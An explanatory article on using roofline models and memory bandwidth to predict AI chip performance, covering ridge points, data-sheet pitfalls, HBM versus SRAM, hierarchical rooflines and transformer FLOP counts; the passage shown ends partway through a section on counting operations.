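# Memory bandwidth and roofline models for predicting AI chip performance

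## The roofline model and the AI workloads it is applied to

The roofline model is a short calculation that gives an upper limit on how fast a program can run on a given processor. It uses the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, the rate at which its memory delivers data, and the amount of arithmetic the program does per byte of data moved. Computer scientists at Berkeley published it in 2009 for scientific programs on ordinary processors. Engineers now also use it for the chips that train and run AI models, where memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

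The roofline model has two limits because a chip can only multiply numbers that have already reached its arithmetic circuits. If the numbers arrive slowly, the circuits sit idle, and adding more circuits does not make the chip faster.

### Speed, memory and intensity

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. AI chips reach trillions of FLOP per second, or TFLOP/s. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. That pair of operations counts as two FLOP, but some authors count it as one, and mixing the two conventions can make a prediction wrong by a factor of two.

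Memory comes in levels. Registers are tiny stores inside the compute units and supply data directly to the arithmetic circuits. SRAM, on the same die as the processor, is fast but takes up a lot of area per bit, so a chip has room for comparatively little of it. Caches, which keep copies of recently used data, are made of SRAM. Larger amounts of data go into DRAM, which is denser and slower and sits on separate dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in stacks beside the processor, inside the same package, while ordinary DRAM sits in modules on the circuit board.

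Each level has a bandwidth, the number of bytes it can deliver per second, and a latency, the delay between a request and the arrival of the data. Memories with very different bandwidths can have similar latencies. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists bandwidths of about 1,638 GB/s for one stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, and 51 GB/s for a module of ordinary DDR5. The bandwidths differ 32-fold, but the paper lists read latencies of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for both.

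The roofline model describes a program by its arithmetic intensity, the FLOP it performs per byte moved from a stated level of memory. Summing a long list of 4-byte numbers takes one addition per number, so its intensity is 0.25 FLOP per byte. Multiplying two large matrices has a much higher intensity, because each number is used in many products once it is on the chip. The level has to be stated because caches supply some of the data a program requests. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns in its teaching slides that the bytes moved to and from DRAM can be very different from the bytes a program requests.

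### The formula and its graph

Suppose a program performs F operations and moves Q bytes, on a chip with peak speed P and bandwidth B. The arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the transfers at least Q/B seconds. If both run at the same time, the program takes at least as long as the longer of the two. Dividing F by that time gives the roofline formula:

**attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, intensity × bandwidth)**

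The intensity is F/Q, in FLOP per byte, so multiplying it by bandwidth in bytes per second gives FLOP per second. The two limits, intensity × bandwidth and peak FLOP/s, are equal at the ridge point, where intensity is peak FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth. A program below the ridge point is memory-bound, and one above it is compute-bound.

A hypothetical chip with a peak of 100 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 1 TB/s has a ridge point of 100 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte gets at most 1 TFLOP/s on this chip, or 1% of the peak. The table also gives the limits for two improved versions of the chip.

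| Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Original chip | Peak doubled | Bandwidth doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 TFLOP/s | 1 TFLOP/s | 2 TFLOP/s |
| 10 | 10 TFLOP/s | 10 TFLOP/s | 20 TFLOP/s |
| 100 | 100 TFLOP/s | 100 TFLOP/s | 100 TFLOP/s |
| 1,000 | 100 TFLOP/s | 200 TFLOP/s | 100 TFLOP/s |

The graph shows intensity on the horizontal axis and attainable TFLOP/s on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. For the original chip, a straight line rises from (1, 1) to (100, 100), then continues flat to the right. It looks like the outline of a roof, with the ridge point at the corner. A program is a vertical line at its own intensity, and its speed is a point on that line at or below the roof. More bandwidth raises the slanted part of the roof, and more peak FLOP/s raises the flat part.

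The roofline model can also describe run time. Berkeley Lab gives the example of evaluating a polynomial for every element of a large data set. Raising the degree of the polynomial adds arithmetic but no data, so the run time stays constant as long as the program is memory-bound. Once the intensity reaches the ridge point, the run time grows with the degree.

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008), the paper that introduced the model, compared AMD's Opteron X2 with its successor, the X4, which had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s but used the same memory channels. The ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, and a program with an intensity below 1 could not benefit from the higher peak. Peak FLOP/s has also grown faster than bandwidth in AI chips. Ma and Patterson report that the peak 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the most widely used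 AI chips, rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold. This raised the ridge point by a factor of almost five.

### What the formula assumes

Many things besides arithmetic and DRAM traffic can slow a program down. Oliker's lecture slides (2018) list cache traffic, the link to the host computer and several properties of the network, and note that performance models usually treat one or a few components as dominant. The basic roofline model includes only arithmetic and DRAM traffic. NHR@FAU's *“Simple” performance modeling* (2022), a lecture from a German university computing centre, lists the conditions this requires: transfers and arithmetic overlap perfectly, the slower of the two alone determines the speed, data arrives in a steady stream so that latency has no effect, and the chip as a whole can saturate its memory bandwidth.

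If arithmetic and memory transfers don't overlap at all, their times add up. The slowdown is worst at the ridge point, where the two times are equal and the program runs at half the predicted speed. At an intensity of 1 on the imaginary chip, the arithmetic would add only 1% to the run time.

Latency can have a much larger effect. To hide it, the chip has to request data well before the arithmetic needs them (prefetching) and keep many requests open at once. Little's law, from queueing theory, gives the amount of data that must be in flight: bytes in flight = bandwidth × latency. At 1 TB/s and 100 nanoseconds, that is 100,000 bytes. A program that must finish one step before it knows what to fetch next may not be able to keep that much in flight, and part of the bandwidth then goes unused. *Balance principles for algorithm-architecture co-design*, by Czechowski, Battaglino and colleagues,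 therefore adds a second term to the transfer time, the latency multiplied by the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps. When the chain is short and each step moves a lot of data, this term is negligible and the plain roofline predicts performance well.

The bandwidth figure depends on how well the software uses the memory. On the Opteron X2, Williams and colleagues measured 15 GB/s with every optimisation in place and 11 GB/s without software prefetching. Bandwidth fell to 4.8 GB/s when they also stopped keeping data in the memory attached to the processor using it. They draw these lower values as "ceilings" under the roof.

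The roofline is therefore an upper bound and a poor estimate of actual speed. Measurements well below it are common and need an explanation. A measurement above it means that one of the inputs is wrong, for example because some of the data came from a cache instead of DRAM.

### From machine balance to the roofline

The comparison of the two times is older than the graph. In 1986 Kung, in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, called a processor balanced for a computation when its computing time equals its input and output time. If the processor's arithmetic becomes *a* times faster and its external bandwidth stays the same, it needs *a*² times as much local memory to stay balanced when multiplying two large matrices. When it multiplies a matrix by a single vector, no amount of additional local memory helps, because the computation uses each number in the matrix only once.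 Kung's analysis assumes that the data are much larger than the local memory.

In *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance* (1995), McCalpin measured the balance of many machines by dividing their peak floating-point operations by the memory operations they could sustain. Earlier definitions used peak figures for both, which ignored the time spent waiting for memory. Shared-memory machines with caches could typically sustain only 5–10% of the bandwidth needed to keep their arithmetic units busy.

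Williams, Waterman and Patterson added the program's intensity as an axis, so that one plot of a machine can be used for any number of programs. According to Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts*, the work began when Williams wanted to estimate the performance of IBM's Cell processor and neither the hardware nor a simulator was available. He published those results in 2006, and Patterson, his thesis adviser, later named the model. Their paper on the model appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2009.

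"Roofline: An Insightful Visual Performance Model for Multicore Architectures" tests the model on four computers and four scientific programs. All 16 measured speeds stayed under their rooflines, and the ridge point predicted performance better than peak FLOP/s did. The Intel Xeon system had a peak of 75 GFLOP/s (billions of FLOP/s) and the Sun T2+ system 19, but the Sun had far more memory bandwidth. On sparse matrix-vector multiplication, with an intensity of 0.25 FLOP per byte, the Sun reached 7.3 GFLOP/s and the Xeon 2.8.

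### Google's first TPU

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which Patterson also co-wrote, was an early application of the roofline model to an AI chip. Google designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to run trained neural networks and had used it in its data centres since 2015. The chip had a peak of 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second (TOPS) and read the networks' weights, their learned numbers, from DRAM at 34 GB/s. Jouppi and colleagues adapted the model to the TPU by counting integer operations instead of floating-point ones and defining intensity as operations per byte of weights read.

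"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" gives the TPU's ridge point as 1,350 operations per byte, but dividing 92 TOPS by 34 GB/s gives about 2,700. The paper's figure is half as large because its intensity figures count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, while the 92 TOPS figure counts them as two. Its ridge points for an Intel Haswell processor (13) and an NVIDIA K80 GPU (9) follow the same convention and would be roughly 25 and 18 by the usual count.

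With that correction, the roofline for the six networks Google used as benchmarks can be compared with the speeds measured on the TPU. The benchmarks include MLPs, which are plain layered networks; LSTMs, which process sequences; and CNNs, which mostly process images and reuse each weight at many positions.

| Network | Operations per weight byte (multiply-add = 1) | Roofline limit (TOPS) | Measured (TOPS) | Measured ÷ limit |
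|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 90% |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 85% |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 43% |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 93% |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 15% |

For four of the six workloads, the formula is within about 15% of the measurement, which is very good for a single multiplication. It is less accurate for LSTM1 and CNN1, for different reasons. LSTM1 uses 600-by-600 matrices, which fit badly into the TPU's 256-by-256 multiplier grid, so about 40% of the grid held no useful weights while it was active. The padding probably wasted bandwidth as well. CNN1 has a high average intensity, but four of its layers have an intensity of only 32, and the chip spent about 35% of its cycles waiting for those layers' weights. A network's average intensity can hide memory-bound layers, so it is safer to apply the formula layer by layer.

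The MLPs and LSTMs are all memory-bound, and Jouppi and colleagues used a performance model of the TPU to test what would have made them faster. Quadrupling the clock rate barely sped up these networks. Replacing the DRAM with the K80's faster graphics memory would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold, lowered the ridge point from 1,350 to 250, and made the chip 3.9 times as fast on Google's mix of workloads (3.2 times after allowing for communication with the host computer).

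Processing requests in batches also raises intensity without new hardware, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. MLP0 had a batch size of 200 requests and an intensity of 200. But larger batches take longer, and MLP0's developers wanted 99% of responses within 7 milliseconds. The TPU could meet that limit with a batch size of 200. The K80 could meet it only with batches of up to 16, which gave 37% of the throughput it could reach without the limit.

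### Transformers

Today's chatbots use transformers, which came after the TPU study. A transformer takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, to predict the next token. It runs in two phases with very different intensities.

In prefill, the chip processes all tokens of the user's prompt at once. It uses each weight it fetches for every token, so it performs large matrix multiplications and is often compute-bound. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. With a single request, the chip reads the weights from memory for every token and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. This is Kung's matrix-vector case, and its arithmetic intensity is far below the ridge point of current AI chips. A chip whose SRAM can hold the entire model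 falls outside Kung's assumption. The roofline still applies, but with SRAM bandwidth and the bytes read from SRAM. Williams and colleagues noted that the slanted line can represent the bandwidth of a cache as well as of DRAM.

Batching raises the intensity of decode as it did for MLP0, but only for part of the memory traffic. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, the system stores two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values, and reads them again for every new token. Each request has its own KV cache, so a larger batch adds cache reads as well as arithmetic. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that the part of decode that reads the cache stays memory-bound at any batch size. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each, they calculate a cache of 1.3 GB for a request of about 4,000 tokens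 and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. The caches for four of the longer requests would take up more memory than the model's weights.

Many recent models are also mixtures of experts (MoE). Some of their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. Using fewer weights cuts both the arithmetic and the bytes read for a single token, but all the weights still have to be in memory. Batching also helps less than in an ordinary model, because different tokens go to different experts, so each expert's weights are used for only a fraction of the batch.

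## Collecting the chip's limits: compute, bandwidth and capacity

A roofline prediction needs three figures for the chip: its peak FLOP/s, the bandwidth of its memory and the capacity of that memory. Capacity does not appear in the formula, but it decides whether a model fits, and therefore which memory the bytes come from. The maker's data sheet usually has all three, and one division then gives the ridge point. For NVIDIA's H100, a GPU announced in 2022, with 16-bit numbers:

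**989.5 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte**

A program that performs fewer than 295 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from the H100's HBM is memory-bound. This threshold, the ridge point, is the chip's peak compute rate divided by its memory bandwidth, and finding the right peak takes some care. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which would put the ridge point at 591 FLOP per byte.

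### Reading a data sheet

Chipmakers calculate peak FLOP/s from the design by multiplying the number of arithmetic units, the operations each unit completes per clock cycle, and the clock rate. The H100 has 16,896 units for 32-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA (2022), and each can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle. The advertised peak of 67 TFLOP/s therefore implies a clock rate of 1.98 GHz. If the chip lowers its clock rate to stay within its power limit, the real peak falls in proportion.

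Neural networks do most of their arithmetic on separate matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. These units have their own peak. Lockwood's public notes on AI hardware give the H100's 16-bit peak as 133.8 TFLOP/s on the ordinary units and 989.4 TFLOP/s on the matrix units.

**Number format.** Numbers with fewer bits take up fewer bytes, and a chip can usually multiply more of them per second. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's peak but more than quadruples the peak of Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation. NVIDIA's page for Rubin lists 4 PFLOP/s (4,000 TFLOP/s) at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. A prediction needs the peak for the format the chip multiplies in and the byte count for the format stored in memory, which can differ. For example, some software stores weights at 4 bits and expands them to 16 before multiplying, so a prediction for it needs the 16-bit peak and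 the 4-bit byte count.

**Sparsity.** The 1,979 TFLOP/s on the H100 page is marked with an asterisk meaning "with sparsity". If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the matrix units can skip those multiplications, and NVIDIA counts the skipped work towards the peak. A model without this pattern of zeros gets the dense peak, which is half as large according to a footnote in an NVIDIA H100 data sheet (2024). Halving the published figure doesn't always give the dense peak. Rubin's 4-bit peak is 50 PFLOP/s sparse and 35 dense, while its 16-bit and 8-bit figures are already dense. The dense 16-bit peak quadrupled from the H100 to Rubin, although the headline figure only doubled.

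The same mix-up occurs in research papers. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (Sharma, 2025) lists the 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip as 4,500 TFLOP/s in the text and 2,200 in a table. The higher figure is evidently the sparse peak.

**Die, package and rack.** A Blackwell GPU is one package containing two processor dies. NVIDIA also sells two of these GPUs with a CPU as a "superchip", and 72 GPUs as a rack. NVIDIA's page for the Blackwell-based GB200 gives figures only for the superchip and the rack. The superchip has a 16-bit peak of 10 PFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 16 TB/s, so each GPU has 5 PFLOP/s and 8 TB/s. The 5 PFLOP/s is a sparse figure. SuperX's reseller page *NVIDIA GB300* labels the same 16-bit rate as sparse for the successor. The dense peak is therefore half that, 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU, which is a quarter of the 10 PFLOP/s on NVIDIA's page.

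Rack names can also be misleading. Lockwood records that NVIDIA first called its Rubin rack NVL144 and then went back to NVL72. The first name counts dies and the second counts packages, for the same 72 GPUs. This doesn't affect the ridge point as long as the peak and the bandwidth are for the same unit, whether that is a die or a rack. But rack and data-centre totals are often rounded. NVIDIA's figures for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs work out to 20 TB/s per GPU, while the figure for a single GPU is 19.2 TB/s.

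**Reads and writes.** HBM's data pins carry traffic in both directions, but only one way at a time, so reads and writes share the H100's 3.35 TB/s. Copying a 1 GB array generates 2 GB of traffic. Links between chips have separate wires for each direction, and manufacturers usually quote the sum of the two. The H100's NVLink connection to other GPUs is listed at 900 GB/s, which is 450 GB/s each way. Its PCIe connection to the host computer is listed at 128 GB/s, or 64 GB/s each way.

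**Units.** Bandwidths use decimal prefixes, but memory makers build their dies in powers of two. A gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, 7.4% more than a decimal gigabyte, so the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3 70B take up 130 GiB. The difference only matters when a model barely fits in memory. The speed of a single pin is measured in gigabits (Gb) per second, and confusing gigabits with gigabytes (GB) causes an eightfold error.

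### Ridge points of seven chips

The table applies these corrections. All peaks are dense except the one for Cerebras, and the GB200 figures are for one GPU.

| Chip | Format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 16-bit | 989.5 | 3.35 | 80 | 295 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 591 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 16-bit | 2,500 | 8 | 186 | 313 |
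| NVIDIA GB200 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 8 | 186 | 625 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 288 | 208 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | 288 | 911 |
| AMD MI300X | 16-bit | 1,307 | 5.3 | 192 | 247 |
| Google TPU v7 | 8-bit | 4,600 | 7.37 | 192 | 624 |
| Groq LP30 | 8-bit | 1,230 | 156 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | unspecified | 125,000 (sparse) | 21,000 | 44 | below 6 |

The first six rows come from NVIDIA's own pages. The AMD, Google and Cerebras rows come from Sharma's comparison and are less certain. NVIDIA acquired the LP30 chip in a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. The LP30's row follows from the rack figures NVIDIA presented in August, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A rack's 256 chips have a total of 128 GB of SRAM, 40 PB/s (40,000 TB/s) of bandwidth and 315 PFLOP/s of 8-bit compute.

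The Cerebras WSE-3 is a processor the size of a silicon wafer. Sharma's table lists its memory bandwidth as 21 PB/s, but the figure in the paper's text is "220+ TB/s", about a hundredth of that. The chip has around 900,000 cores, each with its own memory, so the higher figure amounts to 23 GB/s per core, or about 23 bytes per cycle at a clock of 1 GHz. The lower figure would give each core a quarter of a byte per cycle, which is implausibly low. The peak compute figure includes sparsity, so the dense ridge point must be lower than 6.

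The four HBM chips with a 16-bit row have ridge points between 208 and 313, although their peaks differ by a factor of four. The two SRAM chips have ridge points below 10. A program with an intensity of 8 FLOP per byte can use at most 2.7% of the H100's 16-bit peak, but it is at the LP30's ridge point.

The H100's ridge point in FLOP per byte doubles at 8 bits, but each weight takes half as many bytes. The ridge point is therefore 591 FLOP per weight in both formats, and switching a program from 16 to 8 bits throughout doubles both the compute and memory limits on its speed. On Rubin, the ridge point rises from 417 FLOP per weight at 16 bits to 911 at 8 bits, so programs that were compute-bound at 16 bits can become memory-bound at 8.

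Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a free database of more than 180 AI accelerators, which saves much of the work of collecting these limits. Its computing performance figures come mainly from data sheets, so they are also advertised limits.

### What sets the bandwidth of HBM

The bandwidth of one HBM stack is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each pin, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. Multiplying by the number of stacks in the package gives the bandwidth of the chip. Ma and Patterson list the maximum values for six generations:

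| Generation | Year | Data pins | Gb/s per pin | GB/s per stack | GiB per stack | NVIDIA GPU (stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 | Blackwell (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin (8) |

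HBM differs from ordinary memory in its number of pins. A DDR5 module has 64 data pins and an HBM4 stack has 2,048, so at the same speed per pin the stack has 32 times the bandwidth. So many connections are practical only because the stack is millimetres from the processor, where the wires can be short and very fine. On a circuit board, that many wires would take up far too much room.

Over the first five generations of HBM, the pins got faster but the number per stack stayed the same. HBM4 doubled the number of pins and lowered the standard speed of each one. Making a stack taller adds capacity but no pins, so it doesn't change the bandwidth. For example, NVIDIA's GB300 has 1.5 times as much memory per GPU as the GB200 but the same bandwidth, 8 TB/s.

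Chips can run their memory slower or faster than the speed in the table. The H100's 3.35 TB/s over 5,120 pins is 5.2 Gb/s per pin, well below the 6.4 Gb/s that HBM3 allows. The GB200's memory runs at 7.8 Gb/s per pin. Rubin's runs above the 8 Gb/s that JEDEC, the industry's standards body, specifies for HBM4. NVIDIA had asked its suppliers for 10 Gb/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*.

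An earlier NVIDIA specification, reprinted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, gave Rubin a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, which needs 10.7 Gb/s per pin. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that NVIDIA had edited the specification by the end of October 2026. The new figure is 19.2 TB/s, or 9.4 Gb/s per pin. Peak FLOP/s stayed the same, so the 16-bit ridge point rose from 182 to 208, and the predicted speed of any memory-bound program on Rubin fell by 13%.

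NVIDIA cut the bandwidth of the eight-GPU version of the system further, from 176 to 130 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. That is about 16 TB/s per GPU, or 7.9 Gb/s per pin, roughly the JEDEC speed. Anyone predicting performance for "Rubin" therefore has to state which system the GPU is in.

A designer who needs more bandwidth can also add stacks, until the edge of the die is full. Each stack connects to a strip of circuitry along that edge. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemExplorer*, a tool for designing the memory of AI chips, estimate the maximum number of stacks as

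**stacks ≤ edge length available for memory ÷ (strip length per stack + margin)**

rounded down. Chipmaking machines can't print a die larger than about 26 by 33 mm, and designers typically reserve two of the four edges for links to other chips. That leaves at most 66 mm for memory. An HBM3E stack takes up about 11 mm and an HBM4 stack about 15 mm, so even with no margin a die has room for six HBM3E stacks or four HBM4 stacks. The full H100 design has six HBM stacks around one die, of which the product uses five. Rubin's eight stacks are four for each of its two dies, which by this estimate is the limit.

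HBM also provides the most bandwidth per millimetre of chip edge. The figures in *MemExplorer* work out to about 133 GB/s per millimetre for HBM4, 19 for LPDDR5X (used in phones) and 12 for GDDR7 (used on graphics cards).

### Why SRAM is faster and smaller

Data in SRAM does not have to cross the edge of the die. Designers divide the SRAM into many small blocks, place them beside the arithmetic units and give each block its own wires. All blocks can deliver data in the same cycle, so the total bandwidth grows with the number of blocks. Bandwidth is therefore largely a design choice. Wu and colleagues assume 4 TB/s for a die with 256 MB of SRAM, while the LP30 provides 156 TB/s with 500 MB.

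Short wires also save energy. Wu and colleagues put the energy needed to read one bit at about 0.1 picojoules (pJ) from SRAM, 2.2 from HBM4 and 3 from HBM3E. At 2.2 pJ per bit, reading Rubin's HBM at 19.2 TB/s takes about 340 watts. Ma and Patterson's rough figure of 41 GB/s per watt gives 470 watts. Reading at an LP30 rack's 40 PB/s would take about 700 kilowatts from HBM4 and 32 from SRAM. Patel and Singh give a much higher figure for off-chip DRAM, 1,300 to 2,600 pJ per 64 bits, or 20 to 41 pJ per bit. But that is an order-of-magnitude figure for an older generation of chips, and it would overstate HBM's energy use about tenfold.

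The drawback of SRAM is that it takes up more space per bit than DRAM. An SRAM cell normally needs six transistors to hold a bit, whereas a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. DRAM makers can also stack a dozen or more dies, while SRAM has to share space on the processor with the arithmetic units. One Rubin GPU has 576 times the memory of an LP30. Even the WSE-3, which takes up a whole wafer, holds only about half as much as an H100. SRAM also uses more power than HBM when it isn't being read, at 10 to 50 watts per gigabyte against 0.05 to 0.1 in Wu and colleagues' model.

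Dividing a chip's memory capacity by its bandwidth gives the time it takes to read its entire memory once. This time differs greatly between the two kinds of chip. It is 24 milliseconds for the H100 and 15 milliseconds for Rubin, but 3.2 microseconds for the LP30.

### One roofline for each level of memory

HBM chips have SRAM too, as caches and working memory, so every byte from HBM passes through at least one more level before it reaches the arithmetic units. The hierarchical roofline gives each level its own sloping line. Each level also has its own intensity, because the program moves a different number of bytes at each one:

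**attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, intensity₁ × bandwidth₁, intensity₂ × bandwidth₂, …)**

A hypothetical chip has a peak of 100 TFLOP/s, 1 TB/s of DRAM bandwidth and 10 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth. Its ridge points are 100 FLOP per byte for DRAM and 10 for SRAM. It runs a program that multiplies a large matrix of 2-byte weights by one input vector per request in the batch.

The chip reads each weight from DRAM once and uses it for every request. With a batch of *b* requests, it performs 2*b* FLOP for each 2-byte weight, so the DRAM intensity is *b*. This example ignores the inputs and outputs, which are much smaller than the weights. The arithmetic units reuse data from SRAM less, because the registers have room for only a 16-by-16 block of results. At each step the units load 16 weights and 16 inputs (64 bytes) and perform 256 multiplications and 256 additions, so the SRAM intensity is 512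 ÷ 64 = 8. With a single request, the block is one column wide and the SRAM intensity is about 1.

| Batch size | DRAM intensity | DRAM limit (TFLOP/s) | SRAM intensity | SRAM limit (TFLOP/s) | Attainable (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 64 | 64 | 64 | 8 | 80 | 64 |
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 8 | 80 | 80 |

DRAM limits the speed of the two smaller batches, and SRAM limits the largest. The basic roofline, which includes only DRAM, would predict that the batch of 256 is compute-bound and runs at 100 TFLOP/s. More DRAM bandwidth wouldn't speed up the program at that batch size, but better software might. If the registers could hold a 32-by-32 block, the SRAM intensity would be 16 and the program would reach the peak.

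Wu and colleagues add a correction for SRAM that receives data from DRAM while supplying the arithmetic units. If both transfers share the same bandwidth, the correction subtracts the incoming traffic from the bandwidth available for reading. This lowers the 80 TFLOP/s in the example to about 78. Like the basic roofline, their model assumes that work at the different levels overlaps.

The bottleneck can move back and forth between levels of memory and storage as designers improve them. Kundu, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Technology solutions targeting the performance of gen-AI inference in resource constrained platforms*, calculated this for a model with 13 billion weights on a phone-class processor. The weights were stored in a proposed type of fast flash and passed through DRAM to reach the processor. When the flash was no faster than the DRAM, at 173 GB/s, it was the bottleneck and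 the model generated about 4 tokens per second. Faster flash raised the speed to 5.5 and made the DRAM the bottleneck. Tripling the DRAM bandwidth raised it to 8.9 and made the flash the bottleneck again. Keeping the KV cache and intermediate results in DRAM reduced the traffic from the flash and raised the speed to 12.5.

In these calculations, the storage remained the bottleneck until its bandwidth was about 40% higher than the DRAM's. If the same bytes passed through both and only bandwidth mattered, the bottleneck would shift when the two bandwidths were equal. The difference comes from latency, which was 2 to 100 microseconds for the storage and 0.1 microseconds for the DRAM.

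### Measuring the limits

Programs rarely sustain the advertised limits, and data sheets often omit cache bandwidth. Engineers therefore measure the achievable rates with microbenchmarks, small programs that each push one component as hard as possible.

A microbenchmark measures memory bandwidth by copying or adding up arrays and dividing the bytes moved by the time taken. The arrays must be much larger than the largest cache, which on the H100 is the 50 MB L2. Copying a 4 GB array moves 8 GB, so a time of 2.7 milliseconds would mean 2.96 TB/s, or 88% of the advertised figure. Repeating the test with progressively smaller arrays shows a jump in speed when the data begins to fit in a cache, and the new speed is the bandwidth of that cache. These cache bandwidths give the extra lines of the hierarchical roofline.

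The test also has to keep enough requests open, or it will measure latency instead. At the 100-nanosecond latency that Wu and colleagues assume for HBM, the H100 needs 335,000 bytes in flight by Little's law, or about 2.5 kB for each of its 132 processor cores. Requests also cross the caches and the on-chip network, which adds latency, so the real requirement is higher. NVIDIA states that a small number of threads can use the full bandwidth through the H100's dedicated unit for copying large blocks.

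The usual test of peak FLOP/s multiplies two large square matrices. If each has 8,192 rows and columns, the multiplication takes 1.1 trillion FLOP, which the H100 could finish in 1.11 milliseconds at its 16-bit peak. If each matrix crosses the HBM interface once, the intensity is about 2,700 FLOP per byte, so HBM bandwidth is not a constraint. A measured time of 1.5 milliseconds would mean 733 TFLOP/s, or 74% of the peak. The test should run long enough for the chip to heat up and settle at the clock rate it can sustain. It should also use random numbers, because multiplying zeros takes less power and can make the chip look faster than it is.

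The two measurements affect different parts of the roofline. With the example times above, the H100's ridge point would fall from 295 to about 247. The predicted performance of a memory-bound program would drop by 12%, and that of a compute-bound program by 26%. Multiplying every prediction by the same "efficiency" factor would make at least one of these two predictions wrong.

Usable capacity is also a little lower than advertised. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 GB of usable memory per GPU, compared with a nominal 288 GB. The missing 10 GB could have held the KV caches of seven requests to Llama 3 70B at about 4,000 tokens each.

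## Counting a model's operations and bytes

A program's intensity is the number of FLOP it performs divided by the number of bytes it moves to and from memory. In a transformer, nearly all of both come from multiplying tokens by the model's weights and from attention, in which each token uses the keys and values of earlier tokens. A first count can leave out everything else.

### Matrix multiplication

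Multiplying an *m*-by-*k* matrix by a *k*-by-*n* matrix gives *mn* results. Each result is a sum of *k* products, so the whole multiplication takes 2*mnk* FLOP. If every number takes up *w* bytes and each of the three matrices crosses the memory interface once, the traffic is *w*(*mk* + *kn* + *mn*) bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

**intensity = 2mnk ÷ w(mk + kn + mn) = (2 ÷ w) ÷ (1/m + 1/k + 1/n)**

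The smallest dimension has the largest reciprocal, so it affects the intensity most. For *n* × *n* matrices, the intensity is 2*n*/(3*w*), which grows with *n*. With 16-bit values (*w* = 2) and *n* = 8,192, it is 2,731 FLOP per byte.

In a transformer layer, the *k*-by-*n* matrix holds the weights and *m* is the number of tokens in the pass. In decode, each request contributes one token, so *m* is the batch size *b*. Weight matrices have thousands of rows and columns, so 1/*b* is much larger than the other two reciprocals at small batch sizes, and the formula shrinks to

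**intensity ≈ 2b ÷ w**

Kiyawat, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Sangam*, list matrix shapes and intensities for Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, with eight requests of 128 tokens each. The formula reproduces their figures:

| Multiplication | m | k | n | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value weights, prefill | 1,024 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 768 |
| Attention output weights, prefill | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 683 |
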